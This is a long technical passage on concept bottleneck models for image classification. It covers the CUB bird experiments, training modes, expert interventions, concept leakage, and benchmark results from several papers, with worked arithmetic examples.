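Linear models, additive models and trees need meaningful input features, which a photograph lacks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a neural network to supply them. The network predicts 112 concepts from a photograph of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a logistic regression then uses these predictions to choose among 200 species. Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had also worked in two steps, but ordinary neural networks had become more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy a modern two-step system would lose, and whether people could improve its answers by correcting the concepts it predicted.

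The photographs come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird pictures. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB. Crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, had marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If the crowdworkers had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, Koh and colleagues labeled every crow that way. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share.

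After the vote, all photographs of a species have the same concept values, even photographs that don't show the wings. For a model that learns to predict species from the recorded concepts, the dataset amounts to a table with 200 rows, one for each species.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues trained the encoder and the task predictor in three ways. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from photographs, and the predictor separately learns to predict species from the recorded concept values. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes. In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimising

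error on the species + λ × error on the concepts.

λ sets how much weight training gives to the concepts, and the bird classifier used λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that is not trained to represent the concepts.

| Training | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% |

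The standard network has the same structure but was not trained on concepts. Its concept error is measured with *linear probes*, simple models trained to predict each concept from the network's internal values. The bottleneck lowers accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays with ten concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for the standard network.

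A concept error of 3.4% across 112 concepts means nearly four mistakes per photograph on average. If the mistakes were independent, only about 2% of photographs would have every concept right. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult photographs, so the real share should be higher. But the independent model identifies the right species 76% of the time, so it must often succeed despite some wrong concepts. The concepts are highly redundant, and a few errors rarely change the total enough to give another species the highest score.

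The bottleneck models also made fewer errors than the standard network when the backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%. Several species share each concept, so it appears against many backgrounds during training and is harder to confuse with any one of them.

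### Correcting the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concepts with recorded ones. For the birds, they corrected whole groups of related concepts at once, since someone looking at a wing can name its colour without answering separate questions about red, brown and black. They chose the groups in random order and left out parts that the photograph didn't show. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups. On the x-rays, where they had worked out a good order beforehand, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

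Corrections helped the independent bird model more than the other two. Koh and colleagues explain a similar result on the x-rays by noting that the independent predictor learned from recorded values, which are what a correction supplies, while the others learned from the encoder's outputs. Corrections were also harder to enter in the sequential and joint bird models, where the predictor receives each concept as log-odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so there is no obvious number for "certainly present". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". A joint model that used probabilities instead of log-odds responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the log-odds version.

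These gains are optimistic estimates, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. The simulated expert never makes mistakes, and the corrected values describe the species rather than the individual bird, so each correction reveals information about the correct species. Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the experiment on 25 species, using the crowdworkers' original labels for each photograph. In a single run, accuracy was 39.6% without corrections, 42.5% after correcting up to ten concepts, and 70.6% after correcting all 312.

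### What carries over from logistic regression

The bird model's predictor is an ordinary logistic regression extended to many classes. Each species s has an intercept b and one weight w for each concept, and its score is

score(s) = b(s) + w(s,1) × c₁ + … + w(s,112) × c₁₁₂.

The probability of a species is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all 200 species. For any two species s and t, the log-odds of s over t is score(s) − score(t).

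As in any logistic regression, one can split a score into one contribution per concept and calculate the effect of changing a concept or a weight. For example, raising a species' weight for "black wings" by 0.5 increases its odds against every other species by 65% for black-winged birds and leaves the odds among the other species unchanged.

However, a single weight means less here than in a yes-or-no model, because only differences between the species' weights affect the prediction. Suppose black wings have a weight of 1.5 for crows and 2.5 for ravens. Black wings then cut the odds of a crow against a raven by 63%, even though the crow's weight is positive. Adding the same number to all 200 weights for black wings would not change any prediction. The weights are also harder to interpret because a property such as wing colour is coded as a set of yes-or-no inputs, one per colour, as *Do Concept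 Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) describes. Hardly any real bird would fit the inputs if "red wings" were raised while "brown wings" stayed at 1, just as hardly any real patient would fit if only one of two blood pressure readings were raised.

The sequential and joint models also use a different unit for concepts, log-odds. A one-unit increase in a concept's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 73%, or from 98.2% to 99.3%, and both changes shift the species' score by the same amount. A reader who thinks of the weight as the effect of having black wings will misjudge both changes.

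The larger difference from a classical model is that the inputs are predictions. The score in the braking model from the first section can serve as the log-odds of braking. Suppose an ambulance approaches at a green light and nobody is crossing.

| | Correct concepts | Ambulance missed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | +1 | +1 |
| Ambulance approaching | +2 | 0 |
| Green light | −2 | −2 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 0 | 0 |
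| Score | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of braking | 73% | 27% |

In the right-hand column, the car drives on. The breakdown accurately describes the calculation, in which the green light contributed −2 and nothing counted against it. Because the arithmetic is correct, an engineer can discover the mistake only by looking at the street. Hospital tables also contain errors, but those are made by a clerk, who is not part of the model.

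Weights can also mislead in a less obvious way, by compensating for an encoder's faults. Suppose the encoder returns 0.5 for every green light and 0 for every other light. Sequential training would push the weight of "green light" from −2 towards −4, since −4 × 0.5 gives the same contribution as −2 × 1. With a weight of −4, if a pedestrian crosses at a green light, the score is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 and the car brakes. If a passenger sees the 0.5 and correctly changes it to 1, the score becomes 1 − 4 + 2 = −1 and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. Because the weight reflects both the traffic light and the encoder's error, neither its size nor the effect of a correction is what a reader of the formula would expect.

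Independent training avoids this problem because the predictor never learns from the encoder's outputs. A user who wants to read the weights as statements about birds therefore seems to have good reason to accept the four extra points of error compared with joint training. The predicted attributes still may not mean what their names suggest. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) examines this separate question with tests of leakage and several other properties.

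### Following 22,400 weights

With 112 concepts and 200 species, the layer has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights and 200 intercepts. Its form is as simple as the braking model's, but a person with a printout of the weights would need 22,400 multiplications to predict one answer, which would take more than six hours at one per second. Hard concepts shorten the work because absent concepts contribute nothing. There are too many combinations of concepts, about 5 × 10³³, to list them all. As with the braking model, a user who can see the scores could recover the weights from a few trials (113 here), but would then have to remember all the weights.

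A person can follow a comparison between two species. To find out why the model predicted a crow rather than a raven, they can subtract the raven's weights from the crow's and look at the largest differences among the concepts present. This is useful, and probably all that most users want, but it falls short of functional transparency because the prediction also depends on the other 198 species.

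The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. A linear layer can also be built by hand from the table of species. Each species gets a weight of +1 for every concept it has, −1 for every concept it lacks, and an intercept equal to minus the number of concepts it has. With hard concepts, a species' score is then minus the number of concepts on which the bird differs from the species' row. This layer also has 22,400 weights, but they can be summarized by one rule, which is to choose the species with the fewest mismatches. Anyone with the table can predict the layer's answers and the effect of changing an entry. Learned weights have no such summary, and many different sets of them would fit the 200 rows equally well.

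A common solution to the size problem is to make the layer *sparse* by penalising weights, as the lasso does, until most of them are zero. If each species kept only ten weights, the layer would have 2,000, and a comparison between two species would involve at most 20 concepts, which is few enough to read. But the lasso still chooses arbitrarily between near-duplicate concepts, so a concept missing from a species' list may still be relevant to that species.

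Sparsity also interferes with corrections, because correcting a concept with a weight of zero has no effect. Skirzyński and colleagues give an example with images of two types of fictional robots, Glorps and Drents. The type depends on body parts such as the shape of the head and feet, and a logistic regression predicts it from seven concepts. One of these, whether the robot has knees, is invisible at the resolution of the images, so the encoder can only guess. When the researchers required its weight to be non-negative, the weight became zero. This made the model more accurate without corrections. But correcting every concept raised its accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. The constraint had lowered accuracy on the training data only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so an ordinary accuracy check would hardly have revealed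 the problem. A sparsity penalty that removed the same weight would have the same effect.

One can also shorten the list of concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts are enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, since 2⁸ = 256, and would need only 1,600 weights. But at the encoder's error rate of 3.4%, about a quarter of photographs would have at least one of the eight concepts wrong (again treating errors as independent), and because the list has no redundancy, one error would usually lead to the wrong species. Eight properties that people have names for would probably not divide the birds so neatly, either. Short lists suit tasks like the x-rays, where radiologists already grade arthritis by a handful of signs.

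### Trees over concepts

A decision tree that classifies photographs into 200 species needs at least 200 leaves and therefore at least 199 questions, although each photograph passes through only a few of them. One wrong concept near the root can send a photograph down a branch that doesn't contain the right species. If the predictor adds up the concepts instead, the others may still outweigh the error.

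In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) tried decision trees on the bird data with only 45 of the 112 concepts, to imitate a task with an incomplete list. A tree on hard concepts identified 46.5% of the birds, while a black-box model identified 84.4%. Much of this gap presumably comes from the missing concepts. But a small network designed to produce logic rules reached 56.1% on the same hard concepts, so the tree seems to have lost some accuracy as well.

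Giving the tree probabilities instead of hard concepts raised its accuracy to 55.6%. The questions then concern the encoder's confidence, and a person looking at the bird can't answer them. Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method confines such questions to marked parts of the tree:

1. They train a tree on the recorded yes-or-no concepts.
2. At each leaf, they check whether the probabilities of the concepts already used on the way there can separate the remaining birds any further.
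3. Where they can, the leaf grows a small extra tree, and the improvement serves as a measure of leakage at that point.

In one case the ordinary tree could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extra tree separated them by whether the encoder gave "solid breast pattern" a probability of at least 70%. The researchers plausibly suggest that this works because red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts, while red-bellied woodpeckers often have orange spots on theirs. A similar rule in a model of intensive-care patients made less sense. Under that rule, patients were more likely to survive if the encoder gave a probability above 90% that their kidneys were in a severe condition. For the birds, the mixed tree reached 47.4%, less than one point above the hard tree, so keeping most of the questions answerable lost nearly all of the gain from using probabilities.

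Concept trees can also become too large for people to read. On a set of handwritten digits with concepts such as length and thickness, Ragkousis and Parbhoo's mixed tree had 147 nodes and an accuracy of 49.6%. Allowing smaller groups at the leaves increased the tree to 795 nodes and its accuracy to 55.1%. Allowing still smaller groups roughly tripled the tree to 2,455 nodes but raised accuracy only to 55.2%.

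### Additive functions and polynomials

Replacing the linear layer with an additive model makes no difference if the concepts are hard. A shape function for a concept that is always 0 or 1 has only two points, and a straight line fits any two points exactly. With soft concepts the curves can bend, but they only add a finer response to the encoder's confidence. Additive models become useful when the concepts are real quantities, such as how much a knee joint has narrowed.

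*CAT* (Duong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds quantities of this kind from tables with many columns, without concept labels. The user sorts the columns into groups, such as family history, diet and blood tests for a diabetes model. A small network compresses each group into one number, and the predictor is a polynomial in these numbers. A second-order polynomial in five groups has 21 coefficients, including those for products of two groups, so it is not strictly an additive model. On six datasets, Duong and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than the best alternatives, with a similar number of parameters or fewer.

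The polynomial is easy to write down, but the meaning of its inputs is less clear. The label "diet" guarantees only which columns the number depends on. Because nobody trained the number to match anything a nutritionist would measure, a user can't tell from the label whether a high value is healthy or unhealthy, or what a one-unit difference means. The user could plot the number against the columns to find out, but that means interpreting a small neural network. The approach also depends on having few groups. With the 112 bird concepts as inputs, a second-order polynomial would need 6,441 coefficients for each species.

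### Probabilistic circuits

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, use attributes with several possible values, such as "colour" and "shape" for a traffic sign, in place of many yes-or-no concepts. The encoder returns a probability for each value of each attribute. The task predictor is a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of weighted sums and products that represents how often each combination of attributes and class occurs. The model computes the probability of a class y as

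P(y | image) = Σ P(y | attributes) × P(attributes | image),

where the sum runs over all combinations of attribute values, and the last factor is the product of the encoder's probabilities for the separate attributes.

In the braking example from the first section, the encoder gave 0.4 for the ambulance, 0.9 for the green light and 0.1 for the pedestrian. The car should drive on in only one of the eight combinations, a green light with no ambulance and no pedestrian, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486. The circuit therefore gives braking a probability of 0.514. Each term in the sum corresponds to one combination, for which the rule gives a definite answer, so this use of soft concepts is easier to explain than a weighted sum of fractions. The user can check which combination contributed most to any prediction.

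Developers can learn a circuit from data or write it by hand as a list of rules, each weighted by how often it applies. Chen and colleagues then usually fine-tune either kind of circuit together with the encoder. They tested both kinds on four datasets, which did not include the bird dataset. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Black box | Linear bottleneck | Circuit from data | Circuit from rules |
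|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 99.1 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Celebrity faces | 37.0 | 16.6 | 33.7 | 31.7 |
| Animals | 93.4 | 82.3 | 87.3 | 68.5 |

The circuits did far better than the linear layer on faces, but the task suits them. Chen and colleagues made its classes by pairing unrelated combinations of concepts, the most common with the rarest and so on. A circuit can give each combination its own term, while a linear score cannot in general select two unrelated combinations without also selecting others in between. Their encoder also differs from the linear model's, so the gap can't be attributed to the circuit alone. On animals, the hand-written rules scored 19 points lower than the circuit learned from data.

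Chen and colleagues also prove that the error of the whole model is at most the sum of the errors on the separate attributes plus twice the error of the circuit. For example, four attributes with an error of 2% each and a circuit with an error of 1% give a total error of at most 10%. The proof assumes that the attributes contain everything the image reveals about the class, and that they are independent of one another once the image is known. Chen and colleagues call these assumptions mild, which seems fair for clear pictures of traffic signs but less so for pictures of a foggy junction. The bound is also uninformative for long lists of attributes, because the errors can add up to more than 100%. With 112 concepts at 3.4% each, the sum is more than 380%.

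### When a concept model is worth having

If someone has already recorded the concepts, there is little reason to predict them from a picture. Skirzyński and colleagues compare concept models with neural networks but not with classical models. Their robot experiment comes close to making the second comparison, because its task predictor is a logistic regression trained on the true concepts. Correcting its inputs makes the model very similar to an ordinary logistic regression on tabular data. Accuracy was 84.5% with predicted concepts and 92.0% with perfect corrections, so predicting the concepts from images lowered accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points.

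The concept model is useful because it saves people work. Perfectly correcting at most one concept per robot, the one most likely to change the answer, raised accuracy to 91.8%. Filling in a table would have required seven observations per robot for nearly the same accuracy. A concept model therefore makes sense when the input is an image or text, recording every concept by hand would take a lot of work, and a person can reliably check a few of the concepts.

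That last condition matters because the black-box network in the same experiment was right 88% of the time, so the concept model was less accurate until someone corrected it. A simulated expert who judged each concept correctly 80% of the time brought it to 88.6% by checking at most one concept, but only to 86.0% by checking them all, because the extra checks introduced new mistakes. A language model with about the same average accuracy as the expert was almost no help, because it mostly made errors about the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

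Concept models had a much clearer advantage on a task where the answer follows from many simple conditions. Skirzyński and colleagues asked models to decide whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, and to pass a board to a person unless they could keep their accuracy at 99%. The concept model, which checks the 27 rows, columns and blocks separately, handled 79.8% of the boards without help, compared with 2.6% for the black box. With blurrier images, the accuracy of individual concepts fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, and the share that the concept model handled without help fell to 58.8%.

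None of this helps if the list of concepts is wrong. In another version of the robot task, the researchers replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, the only ones in the training data. Four in ten test robots had feet of some other shape. For these robots, all six foot concepts were correctly "absent", and no correction could indicate whether the feet were pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the model's accuracy was 85.7%, about two percentage points below the black box.

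## Tests of whether learned concepts mean what their names say

Most recent concept models trained on the bird photographs get 95% or 96% of the 112 concept values right. At 96%, about 4.5 values per photograph are wrong. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish semantic transparency, because all photographs of a species share the same labels. An encoder could match every label by recognising the species and returning its recorded properties, without using the pixels of a wing or a beak.

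If a concept called "black wings" matches its name, its value should depend on the wings, change when they change, and give the task predictor no other information. Alshami and colleagues built CBM-Bench to check requirements of this kind separately. They used the bird dataset CUB and two sets of photographs with labelled parts. PartImageNet has 158 classes of animals and vehicles but only 40 concepts, such as "snake head". Pascal-Part has 20 classes and 89 concepts, such as "beak" and "saddle".

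They compared six kinds of model. The autoregressive model predicts the concepts one after another, and two stochastic models learn how concepts vary together. All three pass on hard concepts, while the standard bottleneck passes on probabilities. The *concept embedding* model represents each concept by a vector, here of 16 numbers. Its encoder uses the image to compute one vector for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them in proportion to the concept's probability. The minimal bottleneck adds noise and a penalty to keep unrelated information out of each concept value. The table gives the percentage of correct concepts and answers, averaged over three training runs.

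| Model | CUB concepts | CUB answers | PartImageNet concepts | PartImageNet answers | Pascal-Part concepts | Pascal-Part answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (hard) | 96 | 72 | 98 | 9 | 97 | 58 |
| Stochastic, amortised (hard) | 96 | 73 | 98 | 10 | 96 | 70 |
| Stochastic, global (hard) | 96 | 73 | 98 | 10 | 96 | 52 |
| Standard bottleneck (soft) | 95 | 70 | 99 | 71 | 96 | 80 |
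| Concept embeddings (soft) | 96 | 73 | 98 | 75 | 96 | 81 |
| Minimal bottleneck (soft) | 72 | 74 | 98 | 72 | 77 | 83 |
| Black box | – | 73 | – | 77 | – | 89 |

Concept accuracy is a poor predictor of the other results in the table. On CUB, the minimal bottleneck has the lowest concept accuracy but the highest species accuracy. On PartImageNet, all six models get nearly every concept right, but some get about nine in ten answers wrong.

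### Replacing one attribute

A direct way to test a concept is to change the property it names and nothing else. SUB, a set of synthetic bird pictures, does this by showing familiar species with one attribute replaced, as if a crow had a red breast. Alshami and colleagues measured how often models trained on CUB detected the new attribute and how often they correctly reported that the old one was absent.

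The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of pictures, well below the 50% expected from coin flips. They reported the old attribute as absent in 50% to 61%. If a model ignored the picture and answered "present" at any fixed rate, however low, its two scores would add up to 100%. The six models' sums were between 82% and 92%, so all of them did worse than blind guessing. Unfamiliar-looking synthetic pictures could explain scores near chance, but probably not scores below it. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models tend to memorise the concept values of each species. That fits the results, because a model that recognises the crow and reports a crow's usual attributes will miss the red breast and report a black one.

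The training labels encourage this. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-wide labels with the labels crowdworkers originally gave each photograph. The two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on 84% of those where the crowdworker was most certain. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker saw a property that the species-wide label marks as absent. In the rest, the species-wide label marks a property as present but the crowdworker did not see it, often because the bird's pose hides it.

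An encoder whose outputs exactly matched what the crowdworkers saw would therefore score about 82% on the usual test. A perfect observer would probably do somewhat better, because some of the disagreements are the crowdworkers' mistakes. But no observer can see a tail that is outside the picture, so a model that scores 96% must be inferring such properties from the species. So beyond a certain point, higher concept accuracy on CUB is evidence against semantic transparency.

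### Locating the evidence

CBM-Bench also measures which part of the picture a concept value depends on. *Attribution methods* assign each pixel a number for its contribution to the value. The Energy Pointing Game then calculates what share of the positive attribution falls inside the region that annotators marked for the concept:

score = positive attribution inside the region / positive attribution in the whole image.

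With Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, the models scored 26% to 40% on CUB, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet and 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part. As a baseline, a map that spread its attribution evenly would have a score equal to the region's share of the image. The part sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for Pascal-Part average about 5%, so the maps there are barely better than uniform ones.

The small size of some parts partly explains this. A left eyebrow covers 0.09% of the average Pascal-Part image that contains one, while Grad-CAM usually works on a 7 × 7 grid for this type of network, so each cell covers about 2% of the image. But Input×Gradient, a method that works at the level of pixels, scores no better, at 5% to 6%.

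The scores depend heavily on the attribution method. On CUB, the same models score 53% to 68% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% to 29% with Input×Gradient. The ranking of the models also changes with the method. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient is −0.03 on CUB and −0.37 on Pascal-Part, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Alshami and colleagues can therefore say that localisation is weak under every method on the two part datasets, but they can't determine from these scores which model locates its concepts best.

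Even a perfect attribution map would not show what a concept means. If all the attribution for "black wings" falls on the wings, the value may still depend on their shape or pattern rather than their colour. CBM-Bench's measure of *semantic coherence* has the same limitation. It compares the highlighted regions across pictures with the same concept, and would give a high score to a model that highlighted the whole bird every time. Attribution maps are also of little use for concepts without a location, such as the size of the bird. In a deep network, the features at one position combine information from much of the image, so a highlighted wing doesn't mean that only the wing mattered.

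Saralajew and colleagues avoided this last problem by building an encoder that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so they could look up which patch produced a score instead of estimating it. When they trained the encoder on the species-wide labels, the patch was close to the right part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The encoder often used the head as evidence for wings and tails, presumably because heads are good for telling species apart. When they trained it on labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, although those for tails (8%) and legs (4%) remained low.

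They also blurred the part that a concept names and measured how far the concept's value fell. In a concept embedding model, the probability dropped by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random region. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a person watching the concept values would have seen little sign of the change. Blurring produces images unlike those in training, but the comparison with random regions partly controls for this.

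### How a concept value comes to carry extra information

Leakage can occur even when every concept value is correct. Suppose four species, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and only A and B have a striped chest. An encoder with the single concept "striped chest" gives the following probabilities.

| Species | Striped chest? | Encoder's value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 1 |
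| B | yes | 0.85 | 1 |
| C | no | 0.15 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.05 | 0 |

The concept value always rounds to the correct label, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded value also identifies the species. A linear task predictor can use it to give each species the score 2mc − m², where c is the unrounded concept value and m is the species' usual value. This score is highest for the species whose usual value is closest to c.

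Joint training encourages such a code. Moving the value for B from 0.95 to 0.85 raises the concept error on pictures of B from about 0.05 to 0.16, in the logarithmic units normally used in training. But the task predictor can then distinguish A from B, which can lower the task error by up to 0.69 on pictures of either species. With a small weight on the concept error, such as the 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for the birds, the increase in concept error adds almost nothing to the total loss.

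With this code, a correct intervention can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a person sees that bird B has a striped chest and changes 0.85 to 1, the closest usual value is now 0.95, which is bird A's, so the answer changes from B to A.

CBM-Bench measures this type of leakage with a formula adapted from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*:

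leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) / H(y) − I(cᵢ; y) / H(y)).

ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ is the true one, and y is the answer. H(y) is the *entropy* of the answer, the amount of information needed to identify it, and I is the mutual information between a concept and the answer. With four equally common species, H(y) is 2 bits. Knowing whether the chest is striped halves the number of candidates, which provides 1 bit, while the encoder's exact value provides both bits. The leakage is therefore 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5 for the exact value and 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for the rounded value.

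Parisini and colleagues demonstrate the effect with an artificial task in which the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they gave the concept error a weight of only 0.01, the values of the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept. These values also contained a good deal of information about the second concept, which they call *interconcept leakage*. In their experiments, measures of the two kinds of leakage predicted well how models responded to interventions.

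They list several causes. Training may put too little weight on the concepts, or vectors may give each concept more room than it needs. The list of concepts may also be incomplete. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy may use the tumour's grade as a concept. But the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. That is not on the list, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for grade.

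The remaining cause is a task predictor of the wrong form. A simple last layer is easier to read, but it can make the concepts less trustworthy if it cannot express the correct rule. For example, if the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the true concept values can express the rule, so a linear predictor can become accurate only if the encoder distorts those values.

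*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the basic design. Training a value to predict a concept ensures that the value contains information about that concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. To address this, the paper proposes the minimal bottleneck in the table above, which penalises information beyond the concept.

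### Forty concepts for 158 classes

In CBM-Bench, hard concepts had almost no measurable leakage on any dataset, while soft concepts consistently had some. The effect on accuracy is clearest on PartImageNet, where the hard models got 9% or 10% of answers right and the soft ones 71% to 75%.

Alshami and colleagues also trained a predictor on the true yes-or-no concepts, and it reached only about 12%. It did poorly because concepts such as "quadruped head" and "quadruped tail" show that the animal has four legs and which parts of it are visible, but not which four-legged animal it is. The hard models therefore perform nearly as well as these concepts allow.

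The soft models exceed that limit by about 60 percentage points. The extra accuracy can't come from whether the named parts are present, so it must come from the exact probabilities or the contents of the vectors. Some of this information may be related to the concepts, since a probability can reflect how large or clear a part is, but a user who reads "quadruped head: yes" learns none of it. The standard bottleneck had the highest concept accuracy, 99%, so checking its concepts against the photographs would reveal almost no errors. The minimal bottleneck reached 72% here too, so in this set-up its penalty clearly let through some information beyond the concepts.

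### What a leakage score of zero can hide

The formula compares amounts of information without checking what the information is about. Suppose the encoder confuses striped chests with spotted ones and so loses some legitimate information about the species, but its exact values reveal just as much in some other way. The two effects cancel, and the score is zero despite the leakage. Averaging over separate concepts can also miss information that only a combination of values reveals. The amount of leakage in real datasets isn't known, so they can't be used to check a measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, therefore generated artificial data in which they could set the amount.

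Another problem with CUB is that the species fully determines the species-wide labels, so each true concept already provides as much information about the species as a yes-or-no value of that frequency can. A hard concept can barely provide more, so its leakage score will be near zero even if the encoder predicts every concept from the head alone, including those about the wings.

Saralajew and colleagues instead measured the information by freezing the trained models and fitting new linear predictors to the concept scores alone. For a concept embedding model trained on species-wide labels, these predictors identified 69.7% of species from the exact scores and 69.5% from the rounded ones. Rounding removed almost no information because each species has a unique pattern of recorded concepts.

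For comparison, they trained classifiers on the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, and the best reached only 37.5% accuracy in identifying species. The concepts could support higher accuracy, because the labels come from one crowdworker per photograph and a network may see shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. Still, 37.5% is about half the accuracy usually reported for concept models on CUB, and the properties people noted in the photographs do not seem to account for the difference.

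Saralajew and colleagues next looked for the source of the difference by keeping the training the same and reducing the image area that each concept score could depend on.

| Image area behind each score | Concepts right | Species recoverable from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

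Much of the information about species apparently came from outside the local patch. However, the smallest patches also remove legitimate evidence, since 9 × 9 pixels are too few to show the shape of a wing, and changing the network may have had other effects. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised recoverable species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, a trade-off similar to the one in the example with the striped chests.

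Some information bypasses the concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the embedding model on labels for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of species. A new predictor using only the model's concept scores identified 52.2%, while a predictor given the full vectors identified 68.6%. The information behind the 15-point gap was therefore in the vectors, which users don't normally see and couldn't easily interpret.

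### Purity and completeness

A concept may also fail by overlapping with its neighbours. For its *purity* score, CBM-Bench compares each true concept with every predicted one, using the variation of information:

VI = H(true | predicted) + H(predicted | true).

The variation of information (VI) between a predicted concept and a true one is zero if each value determines the other. The benchmark converts VI into an agreement score, 1 / (1 + VI), and subtracts the second-best agreement from the best. A large gap means that one predicted concept matches the true one much better than any other does. Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets.

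Purity doesn't require a learned concept's best match to be the concept it is named after, so a model that swapped "ambulance" and "pedestrian" would keep its full purity, although its concept accuracy would fall. Purity also depends on how common the concepts are. If a model has perfectly learned two unrelated concepts that are each present in half the images, VI between them is 2 bits, their agreement is 1/3, and the purity is 0.67. If each is present in 1% of images, VI is only 0.16 bits and the purity falls to 0.14. Many parts in Pascal-Part are rare, so its low scores partly reflect the data, as Alshami and colleagues also say.

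*Output completeness* concerns how many concepts a prediction relies on. Alshami and colleagues removed concepts in order of their effect on the correct class and tracked accuracy throughout. On CUB, accuracy averaged over the whole process was between 7% and 11% for five of the models, because it collapsed after a few removals. The concept embedding model averaged 46.5%. Its vectors spread the evidence over many concepts, so a user who reads only the most important ones misses much of the basis for the answer.

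A fast collapse isn't always a good sign. The hard models on PartImageNet had the lowest averages, about 1%, but their accuracy started at only 10%. The measure also doesn't test whether a concept's meaning matches its name, because a concept full of leaked information would rank as highly useful.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Complete lists of concepts are rare, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every property a task will need. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. On CUB, shortening the list hurts independently trained bottlenecks more than those that allow more leakage. PartImageNet is an extreme case of the same problem.

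On this view, leakage is *benign* if it makes up for missing concepts while the model still responds properly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes encouraging this by training models to answer accurately when all their concepts are set to their true values. A concept embedding model can do both. Correcting a concept to "present" selects the vector for "present", but the encoder still computes that vector from the image, so it can carry information about scales after the correction.

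Critics of leakage usually object that it makes corrections unpredictable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that one can test whether accuracy rises as people correct more concepts, and that leaky models can pass. This is a fair reply to the claim that leakage always ruins interventions, but the test measures average accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular correction will have the effect a user expects.

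Another objection is that leakage makes models uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that nobody can test this claim without an agreed definition of interpretability. But inference equivariance is a candidate definition, and the striped-chest model fails it because a user who reads "striped chest: yes" can't predict whether the model will answer A or B.

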